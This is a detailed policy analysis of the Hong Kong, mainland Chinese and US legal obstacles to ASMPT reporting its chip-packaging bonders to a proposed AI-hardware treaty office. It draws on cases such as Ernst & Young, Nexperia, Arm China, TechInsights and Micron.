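A company with shares in Hong Kong must publish audited accounts every year and shorter accounts every half-year. It must also promptly announce any news that would probably move its share price a lot. Most of what outsiders know about ASMPT comes from these disclosures, but they cover finances. For example, ASMPT gives details of its stake in Shenzhen Original Advanced Compounds because the exchange's rules require them for any investment worth at least 5% of a company's total assets. No rule requires ASMPT to list machines or say where they went.

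The rules on disclosing customers are also loose. A company has to publish the share of sales that goes to its five largest customers, but if the share is below 30%, it can say only that. ASMPT therefore disclosed more than it had to when it reported a share of about 16% for 2025. It does not have to name the five customers.

Mainland secrecy law does not automatically excuse a listed company from announcing important news. Under Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance, a company can stay silent if a Hong Kong law or court forbids the announcement. If the ban comes from elsewhere, including the mainland, the company must ask the city's regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), for a waiver. So if Beijing secretly ordered ASMPT to stop servicing a large group of customers, and this was serious enough to affect the share price, ASMPT would have to announce the order or ask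 the SFC for a waiver. ASMPT probably would not have to announce an order to leave five bonders out of a confidential treaty report, because the order would be too small to matter to investors.

The SFC can also demand documents from a listed company, its subsidiaries and its auditor when it suspects fraud or other misconduct, and it can take them to court if they refuse. Howse Williams' *Treating SFC Notices with Care*, a law firm's guide to a recent case, explains that the SFC must first show that the recipient of a demand did not comply. The recipient must then prove that it had a reasonable excuse, which the court must find both genuine and objectively reasonable. Kennedys' *SFC's enforcement of non-compliance with section 183 notice* describes a case in which the court upheld only some of the SFC's claims.

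A treaty office could not use these powers. The SFC can use them only for its own investigations, and the ordinance requires its staff to keep what they learn secret, with some exceptions. One exception lets the SFC help foreign regulators that do similar work, but a body that counts AI hardware does not regulate securities. Hong Kong's legislature would have to change the law before the SFC could collect ASMPT's shipping records for a treaty.

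If ASMPT published its bonder shipments by country, the SFC could investigate a false number that misled investors and demand the documents behind it. This would deter large lies better than small ones, since investors would hardly care whether ASMPT had shipped 95 bonders to China or 100.

### The Ernst & Young case

In one case, the SFC used these powers to obtain papers about Standard Water, a mainland water-services company that applied to list in Hong Kong in November 2009. Its auditor, the Hong Kong firm Ernst & Young (EY), resigned in March 2010 after finding inconsistencies in the company's documents, and Standard Water withdrew its application. The SFC sought the audit papers to find out whether there had been false accounting. EY's mainland affiliate, Ernst & Young Hua Ming, had done the audit work on the mainland, and EY refused to hand over the papers, citing mainland secrecy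 law. The SFC took EY to court in 2012.

The Court of First Instance ruled for the SFC on 23 May 2014 and ordered EY to comply with five demands for documents (SFC 2014) and to pay the SFC's legal costs. Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong Court orders Ernst and Young to hand over auditing records* (2014) explains the court's reasoning.

1. EY already had hard drives in Hong Kong that might contain some of the papers. It said that Hua Ming had sent them by mistake and had forbidden it to release them.
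2. Hua Ming had worked as EY's agent. Under both mainland and Hong Kong law, EY was therefore entitled to the papers that Hua Ming had kept.
3. Legal experts for both sides agreed that mainland law did not ban every transfer of audit papers to Hong Kong. Whether these papers contained state secrets depended on what was in them, and neither expert had seen them.
4. EY had not shown that the papers contained any secrets, so it had no reasonable excuse for withholding them.

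The judge called the state-secrets objection "a complete red herring". He also rejected EY's argument that the SFC should have been the one to ask the mainland regulator for permission.

This helps a treaty in one respect, because it shows that a Hong Kong court will not accept a general appeal to mainland secrecy from a firm that can't point to an actual secret. The argument about agents may also fit ASMPT. If its engineers in Suzhou repair a bonder on behalf of the Singapore subsidiary that sold it, the Singapore subsidiary may be entitled to the repair report, just as EY was entitled to Hua Ming's papers. If a mainland subsidiary has its own service contract with the customer, the argument is weaker, and ASMPT would have to rely on its control of the mainland subsidiary. ASMPT could settle the question in advance by stating in its internal contracts that all service reports belong to the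 Singapore subsidiary.

But the order applied only to the Hong Kong firm. Clifford Chance notes that the SFC and the court could not directly compel Hua Ming to produce anything. The SFC had already asked the mainland securities regulator for the papers, but Hua Ming disputed that regulator's authority over it, and the regulator provided none.

EY appealed, and the SFC (2014) said in a July speech that the appeal was about documents in EY's possession but located with its mainland affiliate. These are the documents most like ASMPT's mainland service reports, and no higher court ruled on them. EY dropped the appeal in July 2015 because it had produced everything, according to the SFC's *EY's appeal over audit working papers discontinued* (2015). The SFC thanked the mainland regulator for its help, so it seems to have needed some mainland cooperation even after winning in court.

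Mainland rules changed that same month. SCMP's *SFC wins Hong Kong case against EY, but future problems loom* describes a new finance ministry rule as a ban on auditors taking papers out of the country, while Charltons' *Ernst & Young Discontinues Appeal over Producing Chinese Audit Working Papers* (2015) says it requires them to get consent first. Either way, an auditor in EY's position could now cite a specific rule. Bloomberg Law's *New Chinese Regulations Reiterating Rules on State Secrets* (2015) warned that the SFC's victory had not settled the matter.

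The ruling is also older than Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which restricts giving mainland data to foreign authorities. Hong Kong is part of China, so its courts are not foreign under the Chinese wording, although the word "overseas" in the official English version makes this less certain. A Hong Kong regulator might therefore be able to get mainland data more easily under Article 36 than one in Singapore. But the SFC would be the wrong regulator for a treaty because it investigates misconduct in Hong Kong's markets.

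### What Beijing decides for Hong Kong

The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, determines how much mainland law ASMPT's Hong Kong staff have to obey. CECC's *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* gives the full text in Chinese and English. The CECC is a commission of the US Congress and government that monitors China. Four articles matter most for a treaty.

Article 13 makes Beijing responsible for Hong Kong's foreign affairs, though Beijing authorises the city to handle some external business itself. Article 151 lets Hong Kong make its own agreements in fields such as trade, finance and shipping. A treaty limiting AI would concern national security, so Hong Kong almost certainly could not join by itself.

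Under Article 153 of the Basic Law, Beijing decides whether a treaty that China joins will apply in Hong Kong, after asking for the Hong Kong government's views. China could therefore ratify an AI treaty and leave Hong Kong out. Because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, a dealer there could then import bonders without declaring them to anyone under the treaty. The other parties should make China's membership conditional on including Hong Kong. If China stays out of the treaty, Beijing could still authorise arrangements for applying it in Hong Kong under Article 153, but would have little reason to.

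The fourth is Article 18, which is reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. Under this article, national laws apply in Hong Kong only if they are listed in Annex III. The standing committee of China's legislature can add laws to the annex after consulting the Hong Kong government and a committee on the Basic Law, but only laws on defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside Hong Kong's autonomy.

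Annex III contained fourteen national laws in 2023, according to Hong Kong's trade office in New York (HKETO New York), and none seems to have been added since. The twelve on the list in 2007 included laws on consular privileges, territorial waters, the military garrison and the assets of foreign central banks, according to China Daily (2007). The two later additions were the National Anthem Law and the National Security Law of 2020. The Data Security Law, the Export Control Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the State Secrets Law are not on the list. Those four laws therefore do not stop a Hong Kong employee from sending a record to Geneva if the record is in Hong Kong and nobody broke mainland rules to obtain it.

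Beijing could change this within a day, so a treaty office's request for ASMPT's records could become illegal on the day it was made. According to the Hong Kong Government, the standing committee adopted the National Security Law on 30 June 2020 and added it to Annex III the same day. The Chief Executive, the head of the city's government, brought it into force at 11 p.m. that day through the Hong Kong Government's *Promulgation of National Law 2020* (2020).

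The limit to defence, foreign affairs and similar matters would give ASMPT little protection. Beijing could easily describe a ban on answering a foreign treaty office as a matter of foreign affairs. Davis, a legal scholar critical of Beijing's policy, told a US congressional commission that Hong Kong's courts may not review national legislation and must follow the standing committee's interpretations of the Basic Law (Davis 2021). So in practice, the standing committee decides whether its own additions to Annex III are valid.

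But Beijing has also held back from adding a law when doing so might have hurt the city's finances. In August 2021 the standing committee considered adding the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese people and companies. One delegate had predicted it would very likely pass, according to Debevoise's *The Proposed Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Hong Kong* (2021). The committee did not vote, and Tam Yiu-chung, Hong Kong's member, said it would "continue to study related issues", as quoted in Caixin Global's *China's top legislature postpones vote to apply anti-foreign sanctions law* (2021).

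Carrie Lam, then Chief Executive, supported the addition but had advised Beijing to design it to avoid serious harm to Hong Kong's position as a financial centre. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong's Lam says she has no other choice* (2021) adds that the delay led to speculation that Beijing feared for international confidence in the city. The committee does not appear to have returned to the proposal. The addition would have caught international banks between Chinese and American law, which gave Beijing a strong financial reason to wait. A narrow rule against reporting on chip machines would affect far fewer banks, so the 2021 delay is only weak evidence that Beijing would hesitate to impose such a rule on ASMPT.

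Beijing's 2026 regulations on foreign jurisdiction, Decree 835, do not apply in Hong Kong either, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Issues New Regulations Countering Foreign States' Extraterritorial Restrictive Measures*. But a group with mainland assets may still be exposed. Casares-Lauritsen observes in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that China's countermeasures have already reached Hong Kong affiliates of companies in disputes that began elsewhere.

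### Answering a treaty office from Hong Kong

Suppose a treaty secretariat in Geneva asks a finance manager in ASMPT's Hong Kong office for the delivery addresses of twelve bonders in Suzhou. Hong Kong has no general ban on sending business data abroad, and the section of its privacy law on sending personal data abroad has never taken effect. But the manager would need to consider two security laws.

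The first is the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which Hong Kong's own legislature passed in March 2024. Under the ordinance, a secret is a state secret if it falls in one of seven fields, which include defence, economic and social development, and technology, and if disclosing it without lawful authority would be likely to endanger national security. The definition covers secrets of the whole country as well as those of Hong Kong, so a fact about a mainland chip plant could be a state secret in Hong Kong even though the mainland's State Secrets Law does not apply there.

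The manager would have a good defence for disclosing an ordinary plant's address. The carrier, the customs agent and the customer's suppliers all know it, so it is hardly a secret, and it is hard to see how revealing it would endanger the country. The offences also generally require that the person knew, or had good reason to believe, that the information was a state secret. She would be at much greater legal risk if one of the twelve bonders had gone to a plant that makes processors for the Chinese military. Mainland officials are supposed to mark secret documents, but the Hong Kong definition does not depend on a mark, so she would have to judge the likely harm herself. Unlawful disclosure carries up to ten years in prison.

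The same ordinance created an offence of external interference, with a maximum of fourteen years. Prosecutors have to prove three things:

- The person intended to interfere in certain public matters, such as how the Chinese or Hong Kong government makes policy, or China's relations with another country.
- She collaborated with an "external force". The definition includes foreign governments and international organisations, so it would cover a treaty secretariat.
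- She used improper means, such as violence, threats, a serious misrepresentation or another criminal offence.

An employee who truthfully answers a question about deliveries meets only the second condition, as long as answering is not itself a crime. But if the delivery address is a state secret, disclosing it is an offence, which counts as improper means. Whether the interference rules put her at risk therefore depends largely on the definition of state secrets. A separate espionage offence, with a maximum sentence of twenty years, covers giving useful information to an external force. It requires an intent to endanger national security, which an employee doing a routine company duty would not normally have.

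The other law is the National Security Law of 2020. Article 29 makes it a crime to unlawfully provide "state secrets or intelligence concerning national security" to a body outside China. The penalty is usually three to ten years in prison, and up to life in grave cases. The law does not define intelligence. A single delivery address might not count, but a prosecutor could more easily argue that a full list of ASMPT's bonders in China does.

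Two other articles make the outcome harder to predict. Under Article 47, when the question of whether evidence involves state secrets comes up, courts must ask the Chief Executive, whose certificate is binding. The manager's lawyer might persuade a judge that everyone in the industry knew the address, and still lose if the Chief Executive certified that it was secret. Under Article 55, Beijing's security office in the city can take over certain cases, including complicated ones that involve foreign countries, and mainland criminal procedure then applies. ASMPT's Hong Kong employees could therefore end up before a mainland court, though prosecutors would rarely choose this for a dispute over business records.

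### How the government and its critics read these laws

The Hong Kong government maintains that the laws target a very small number of people and do not affect normal business. It can point to Articles 4 and 5 of the 2020 law (official Hong Kong Government text), which protect rights such as free speech and require the authorities to follow the rule of law. It also stresses that the 2024 ordinance requires a threat to national security and that prosecutors must prove what the accused knew or intended. On this reading, a manager could safely answer a factual question about a commercial sale.

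Critics reply that the terms are too broad for anyone to know in advance what is safe. When the legislature passed the ordinance, for example, the European Union singled out the ordinance's provisions on state secrets and external interference. The seven fields also closely resemble the list in the mainland's broadly worded State Secrets Law. Davis's point about the courts strengthens this criticism, since Hong Kong judges cannot strike down the 2020 law or overrule Beijing's interpretation of it.

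The government is probably right about almost all of ASMPT's records. No Hong Kong prosecution seems to have involved a company's sales or service files, and the city would lose much of its business if employees were afraid to discuss deliveries with foreigners. As on the mainland, the few reports about hidden plants are the dangerous ones. The Chief Executive might certify such a plant's address as secret, and a company employee with a great deal to lose would have to decide whether to send it.

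ASMPT could avoid most of this risk by having its Singapore staff answer the secretariat from records in Singapore, so that the Hong Kong office would never need to see the request. This would protect the employees better than it would protect the company, because the National Security Law is written to apply to anyone anywhere in the world. Hong Kong could not easily arrest a manager in Singapore, but she might have to avoid travelling to Hong Kong or the mainland, which would be awkward because more than half the company's staff are there.

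### A Hong Kong law for inspectors

Hong Kong already has a law for international arms inspections. The Chemical Weapons (Convention) Ordinance, chapter 578 of its laws, implements a worldwide treaty that China joined in 1997. Companies need a permit to make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. They must keep records and report to the Trade and Industry Department, and international inspectors can visit their plants with Hong Kong officials. Beijing passes the city's declarations to the treaty's governing organization in The Hague.

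An AI treaty could copy most of this. An ordinance might require anyone in Hong Kong who owns, sells or services a bonder to report it. It might also let inspectors visit the warehouse of the dealer who bought ten and resold six. The state-secrets offences apply to disclosure without lawful authority, so the ordinance could solve much of the finance manager's problem by stating that disclosure to an inspector has lawful authority. Employees would still want Beijing to confirm this, because the National Security Law overrides local laws that conflict with it.

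However, the chemical ordinance applies to places in Hong Kong and does not give inspectors access to a Hong Kong company's files about factories on the mainland or abroad. If a treaty required ASMPT's Hong Kong office to report on machines in Suzhou, the new ordinance would have to cover records as well as premises, and mainland officials might object that it offered a way around their own rules.

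Hong Kong's legislature was also slow to pass the chemical law, which came in 2003, six years after the convention took effect. Treaties do not automatically bind companies in Hong Kong, so ASMPT's staff there would not be legally required to report under an AI treaty until the city passed its own law. Six years would be long enough for a chipmaker to build and equip a hidden plant, so an AI treaty should set a deadline for passing such laws.

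### Licences and sanctions

Until such a law exists, Hong Kong's trade controls are its best source of information about bonders. Traders need a licence both to import and to export strategic goods, which include weapons and many products with military uses. Most places license only exports. If bonders were strategic goods, the dealer would have to apply before the ten machines arrived and again before six of them left for Shenzhen, and officials could ask about the final user each time.

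Ordinary bonders do not appear to be on the list. Hong Kong takes its list from agreements among exporting countries, which have focused more on the machines that make chips on wafers than on the machines that package them. For unlisted goods, traders usually file only a declaration, within fourteen days after shipment. The simplest fix would be for the exporting countries to add high-precision bonders to their lists, after which Hong Kong would normally add them too. That would not need a new treaty, though Beijing might object if it saw the addition as aimed at China.

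Hong Kong would be much less likely to enforce a ban on selling bonders. On instructions from China's foreign ministry, it enforces United Nations Security Council sanctions, but it does not enforce sanctions imposed by individual countries or groups of countries. In October 2022, a yacht linked to a Russian businessman under American and European sanctions anchored in the harbour. Hong Kong's Chief Executive, John Lee, said the city would not act because those sanctions had no basis in its law.

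If a group of countries that did not include China agreed to cut off a company that hid AI hardware, the agreement would not bind Hong Kong. ASMPT's Hong Kong subsidiaries could lawfully keep selling that company spare parts, unless another country's laws applied to them. A Security Council resolution would bind Hong Kong, but China can veto one.

### How the United States treats Hong Kong

Until 2020, American law treated Hong Kong more favourably than mainland China, which made it easier to export sensitive technology to Hong Kong. In June and July 2020, the US Commerce Department suspended the licence exceptions that applied to Hong Kong but not to the mainland, according to Crowell's *US Export Controls and Hong Kong*. On 14 July, President Trump signed Executive Order 13936, which declared a national emergency over Hong Kong and ended its separate treatment under various American laws.

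For ASMPT, this means moving a machine or technical file from Singapore to Hong Kong raises much the same American licensing questions as moving it to Shenzhen, if it contains enough American technology for those rules to apply. It also affects where a treaty office should keep its records, because the US government would probably distrust an archive in Hong Kong for the same reasons it ended the city's special treatment.

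In July 2026 the United States let the national emergency lapse. China's commerce ministry said Washington had confirmed that the order "will be terminated", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes U.S. decision not to extend Hong Kong-related national emergency* (2026). But the State Department told the AP that the order otherwise remains in effect, and that Hong Kong is still not autonomous enough to justify separate treatment under the laws the order lists. A Treasury official said 39 of the 48 people affected by the lapse would remain sanctioned under another law.

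The State Department's account is better evidence of current American policy because the order is American. In an August letter published by the Office of Rep. McGovern (2026), members of Congress who opposed the lapse also accepted that the order was still in force. But China's statement suggests that it expects more. Hong Kong Watch, a campaign group that opposed the decision, warned that it could lead to the return of Hong Kong's exemptions from export controls.

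If those exemptions returned and covered bonders or their parts, dealers could bring more of this equipment into Hong Kong without an American licence. American officials would then have fewer licence applications to compare with ASMPT's reports. This would weaken one of a treaty office's outside checks just when the office needed better records of what left Hong Kong for the mainland.

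## Conflicting orders and retaliation if China stays outside the treaty

Suppose Singapore joins an AI treaty and China does not. Singapore orders ASMPT to report every thermo-compression bonder it sells worldwide, and Beijing forbids ASMPT's mainland units to help. ASMPT could still report much from its Singapore records, but its information about machines in China would go out of date, and Beijing could punish the whole company for reporting. Several chip companies have faced parts of this conflict since 2020.

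### How the two orders would collide

Beijing would probably use Decree 835, its April 2026 regulations against overreaching foreign measures. Based on the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"*, the dispute might go as follows.

1. ASMPT's head office receives Singapore's order and asks each subsidiary for the serial number, buyer, address, installation date and service history of every bonder.
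2. China's Justice Ministry examines the order and may consult Singapore. If it then announces that the order is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to.
3. Officials visit the mainland units, copy files and interview managers. If the units keep sending records, the ministry can issue a prohibition order that names them.
4. The managers stop sending installation and service reports. Defying a prohibition order can bring fines, trade restrictions and a ban on leaving China, while the head office can do little worse than dismiss them.
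5. ASMPT files its report in Singapore with gaps.
6. Beijing decides whether to punish ASMPT for the part that Singapore did report.

At the fifth step, Singapore would have to decide whether an incomplete report breaks its own law. Fining ASMPT for records that Beijing was withholding would punish the company for something it could not fix, but accepting every gap that ASMPT blamed on China would give it an easy excuse for not seeking the information. Singapore could instead require ASMPT to list, by serial number, each machine for which it lacked current information and to give the reason, so that inspectors would at least know how many machines were affected.

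The mainland units might also get permission to report some information. Article 6 of Decree 835 lets Chinese citizens and organisations ask the Justice Ministry to approve limited compliance with a banned foreign measure. The units are foreign-owned but registered in China, so they could probably apply. A request to confirm serial numbers would have a better chance of approval than one to send addresses and running hours.

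### What the head office would still know

If ASMPT builds its bonders in Singapore, the head office would keep their manufacturing and shipping records whatever Beijing did. These would list each machine's serial number, first buyer, first delivery address and dispatch date. The head office would also keep any service reports that the mainland units had already copied to Singapore.

Singapore would lose track of machines that moved after the ban. As an invented example, suppose ASMPT has 90 bonders in China on the day of the ban, and a tenth of them move to a new address each year. Singapore's records would have the wrong address for about nine machines after one year and about 24 after three. Nobody in Singapore would know which ones, and a hidden plant might need only about five for its memory stacks.

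Orders for spare parts would help a little. If the parts come from Singapore, the head office can see how many China uses in total, even if the mainland units no longer say which customer needs them. If ASMPT had sold 90 bonders in China but the mainland units ordered enough heaters for 110, someone might have brought in 20 more from another country, or might be running the 90 much harder than usual.

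ASMPT could get more information by refusing to ship a part until the customer gave the machine's serial number and address. But a customer who refused would lose production, and Beijing could accuse ASMPT of disrupting normal business, which is more serious under several Chinese laws than filing a report.

### Which Chinese laws a report could trigger

Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) traces how China built its powers of retaliation from 2020. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes what triggers the older powers. The last column below is an assessment based on the wording of the rules, because China does not seem to have applied any of them to a treaty report.

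| Rule | Trigger | What Beijing can do | Would reporting alone qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | A foreign firm endangers China's interests, breaks off normal dealings with Chinese firms or discriminates against them | Bar the firm from trade with China and new investment there, and fine it | Possibly, because "interests" is a broad term |
| Blocking rules (2021) | A foreign law improperly stops Chinese parties from trading normally with a third country | Forbid people to obey the foreign law | Probably not, because a report stops no trade |
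| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) and its 2025 implementing rules | A foreign state takes discriminatory measures against Chinese people or organisations | Freeze assets, refuse visas, and ban deals and data transfers | Probably not, unless the reports lead to action against Chinese buyers |
| Decree 834 (2026) | Foreign bodies discriminate against China over supply chains, or foreign firms disrupt normal business | Investigate, then restrict trade and investment | Possibly, if Beijing sees a threat to its supply chains |
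| Decree 835 (2026) | A foreign state improperly applies its law to conduct elsewhere | Forbid compliance, and list and penalise those who take part | Quite likely |

Decree 835 is the best fit because it can apply to a foreign measure that neither discriminates nor bans trade. The Justice Ministry must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China. Singapore has a strong connection to a bonder that a Singapore company built and shipped, but a weaker one to a repair that a Chinese subsidiary carried out in Suzhou. Singapore could therefore weaken Beijing's objection by asking only for records that the Singapore companies hold or have a right to obtain.

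Beijing would find harm the easiest point to argue, since a list of bonders helps outsiders estimate how many AI chips China can make. The treaty would help Singapore on international law because many states would have agreed to the reporting duty, but China could answer that it had not.

Keeping the mainland units out of the process would not fully protect the head office. The law firm Han Kun (2026) reads Decree 835 as covering organisations outside China that carry out a banned measure. The decree also created a Malicious Entity List for foreign organisations that promote or take part in such a measure, and Beijing can extend the penalties to companies that a listed organisation controls. Morgan Lewis warns that "promote" may cover lobbying, so ASMPT might run a risk by publicly helping to design the reporting system, even before it filed any reports.

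The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law would matter more if the treaty also restricted sales. If treaty members refused to sell bonders to China because it had not joined, Beijing could easily call that discriminatory. The 2025 implementing rules, known as Decree 803, expanded the penalties to include bans on data transfers, bans on leaving China and the seizure of intellectual property. Chinese companies can also sue people who carry out foreign discriminatory measures. Morgan Lewis describes a 2024 claim in the Nanjing Maritime Court that settled for 99.7 million yuan.

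The 2021 blocking rules fit this scenario less closely. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes an order that China's commerce ministry issued under them on 2 May 2026. The order barred Chinese people and organisations from recognising or obeying American sanctions on five oil refiners accused of trading in Iranian oil. Those sanctions froze assets and banned transactions, which a reporting order would not do.

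Decree 834 could apply to the treaty's secretariat, because Article 14 of the decree covers measures by international organisations. The commerce ministry's investigators may seek to work on site in another country under procedures it published in June 2026. CISTEC warns that if that country objects, the ministry might treat the objection as a refusal to cooperate and quickly find that harm has occurred. The ministry can end an investigation if the target changes its conduct or agrees a settlement, so it could use an investigation of ASMPT to bargain over what the company reports.

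All this gives treaty drafters a reason to keep the duty to report separate from any ban on sales, because a Chinese packaging plant that still receives its machines and parts would find it hard to sue over a loss.

### Nexperia, a chip company split by opposite orders

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025, the Dutch government barred it for a year from making significant changes to its assets, technology, operations or staff, because it feared they would move to China. A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which disrupted supplies to carmakers. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that both governments eased their restrictions that November, but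 in February 2026 the Dutch court kept its measures in place while an inquiry continued.

The governments' retreat did not reunite the company. Five of Nexperia's Chinese units had stopped following instructions from the Dutch head office in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, and it says it no longer controls them. Employees in China lost access to their company accounts in March 2026. By the end of August, the Chinese operations were running a new business system that held all their data, Wingtech said in a filing reported in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*. (Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.)

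The dispute is still in the courts on both sides. In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia, related companies and three executives in Dongguan for about 8 billion yuan. It claimed they had carried out, or helped carry out, discriminatory Dutch measures. The Dongguan court has not yet tried the case, but in August it froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese units, until August 2029.

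In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang in the Netherlands for damages it puts at US$2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The same month, a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports.

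The Chinese units took control of their own data once they had their own computer system, and ASMPT's mainland units could do the same with service reports. They would probably do it sooner if the Singapore head office cut off their accounts as punishment, so the head office should copy the records it is entitled to before changing anyone's access.

The split also kept Wingtech's auditor from verifying 57% of the company's assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech can't enter. Wingtech is a Chinese parent cut off from its foreign units, but ASMPT would have the same problem if it lost its mainland units. It could not vouch for its accounts in China, and a treaty office would lose one of its better outside checks.

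In the Dongguan case, three Nexperia executives are defendants because, on Wingtech's account, they followed Dutch measures. ASMPT's managers in Singapore could face a similar claim for obeying a foreign government, and a Chinese court could freeze the group's shares in its mainland subsidiaries and in Shenzhen Original Advanced Compounds long before any trial.

Unlike Nexperia, ASMPT has no Chinese parent to support its mainland units against the head office. Those units also probably depend on Singapore for bonders and many of their parts. Nexperia's Chinese operations, by contrast, have begun to qualify local wafer suppliers and make chips on their own. If ASMPT's mainland units broke away, they might keep making their older products, but they would soon have few bonders to sell. They therefore seem much more likely to quietly refuse to send records than to split openly from the company.

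### Arm China and the company seal

A parent company can own a Chinese unit and still be unable to direct it. Arm, the British processor designer, sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of investors in 2018. In June 2020, the unit's board voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest, but he stayed for almost two more years. Wu was the unit's registered legal representative, the person who can sign for a Chinese company, and he held its seal, which Chinese companies stamp on contracts and official filings. The owners could not easily register a replacement without his cooperation, and the authorities in Shenzhen recorded a new representative only in April 2022.

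Even after that, Arm said in its 2023 share prospectus that it did not control Arm China, although the unit had provided roughly a quarter of its revenue in the previous financial year.

ASMPT is in a better position because its mainland units are subsidiaries, so it has the votes to replace their managers. But a vote in Singapore would not be enough to remove a manager in Shenzhen if he holds the seal and the local registry is slow to accept the change. Wu stayed in control even though Beijing issued no public order in his favour. A manager who could show the registry a prohibition order from the Justice Ministry would have a far stronger case for staying.

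ASMPT could prepare by giving the legal representative's post, the seal and the bank authority to different people, and by checking who can delete records from the service system. This would help against a manager acting alone, but not much if state security officers told all of these people to obey.

### TechInsights and a ban on information

TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. It produced the estimate of Hanmi's share of the bonder market, and it helped reveal that Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, used chips from TSMC despite American sanctions. China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List on 9 October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* suggests that the Huawei work was the reason, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

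The listing bars TechInsights from trade with China and from new investment there. It also bars organisations and people in China from dealing with the company, particularly from sending it data or sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, reports that nine TechInsights subsidiaries are also on the list and gives no date for any removal.

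China has since suspended the same kind of ban for some American companies, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes 11 American entities listed in April 2025 and does not mention TechInsights, so the ban on TechInsights probably still applies.

This is the closest case to treaty reporting, if Beijing was punishing the company for what it found out about Chinese chips. But TechInsights needs little from China because it can buy a phone or a server and take it apart in Canada, while ASMPT needs engineers and customers in China. A ban with the same wording would also apply to ASMPT's mainland units, since they are organisations in China, and read literally it would stop them from sending a repair report to their own parent. Chinese factories would also need permission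 to buy spare parts from Singapore.

Beijing has become more willing to use the list. Morgan Lewis counts 67 additions in 2025, compared with three in 2024. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) says that it targets very few companies and that those acting in good faith need not worry. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025) reports that most of the firms listed alongside TechInsights were in the defence and intelligence sectors. ASMPT would therefore be an unusual addition.

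### Micron and a partial ban

Beijing could also punish ASMPT without using the anti-sanctions laws. In March 2023, China's cyberspace authority began a security review of products from Micron, an American memory chip maker. On 21 May, it announced that the products had failed and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. It published almost no technical detail.

Micron said that about a quarter of its revenue came from companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong, and that about half of this revenue was at risk. It kept selling memory for phones and cars in China and announced new investment in its packaging plant in Xi'an. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had not recovered. China does not seem to have lifted the restriction.

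A similar loss would hurt ASMPT badly but would not put it out of business. Half of its Chinese revenue in the first half of 2026 was about HK$1,880 million. At the group's average gross margin, losing that revenue would have removed HK$774 million of gross profit and cut adjusted operating profit from HK$1,243 million to about HK$470 million. Directors who expected such a loss might well question whether disclosing a few addresses in a treaty report justified it.

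China would need a different legal route from the one it used against Micron, since a packaging plant is probably not critical information infrastructure and a bonder is not a network product. But officials could get much the same result by advising large buyers to choose other suppliers. China could replace Micron's chips with memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or CXMT. It could buy ordinary wire bonders from Kulicke & Soffa and Chinese makers instead of ASMPT, and keep buying the advanced ASMPT machines it needs.

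### American rules on machines made in Singapore or Malaysia

ASMPT may already face a milder version of these conflicting orders, because the United States claims authority over some machines made abroad. On 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules that can each apply to a machine built with American technology or containing chips made with that technology, which would include most modern factory equipment. The rules exempt exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, but not from Singapore or Malaysia.

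One of the rules covers listed types of advanced equipment going to any buyer in China. Those types mainly process wafers, and thermo-compression bonders do not appear to be among them. The other rule covers a much wider range of equipment, including some machines that assemble chips, but only if it involves Chinese companies that BIS marks with "footnote 5" on its Entity List, an American blacklist. A bonder made in Singapore or Malaysia could therefore need an American licence for one Chinese buyer and not for another.

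Whether it does depends on each model's specifications and how ASMPT classifies it. A treaty office should ask for that classification, because it would show which sales have already been through an American review. The office could also ask how ASMPT checks that a buyer is not acting for a blacklisted company.

Later changes have not clearly brought more bonders under the rules. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, but then suspended the change as part of a truce with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). If the suspension ends then, ASMPT will need better records of who owns its customers. Those records would also help a treaty office look for front companies.

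A larger rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers advanced chips and related equipment, software and technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule requires licences to send such chips to Singapore and Malaysia, with exceptions for some American-linked companies, and tightens the conditions under which packaging contractors may ship them. It does not appear to control the contractors' bonders, but it makes contractors check more carefully whose chips they are packaging, information that ASMPT usually lacks.

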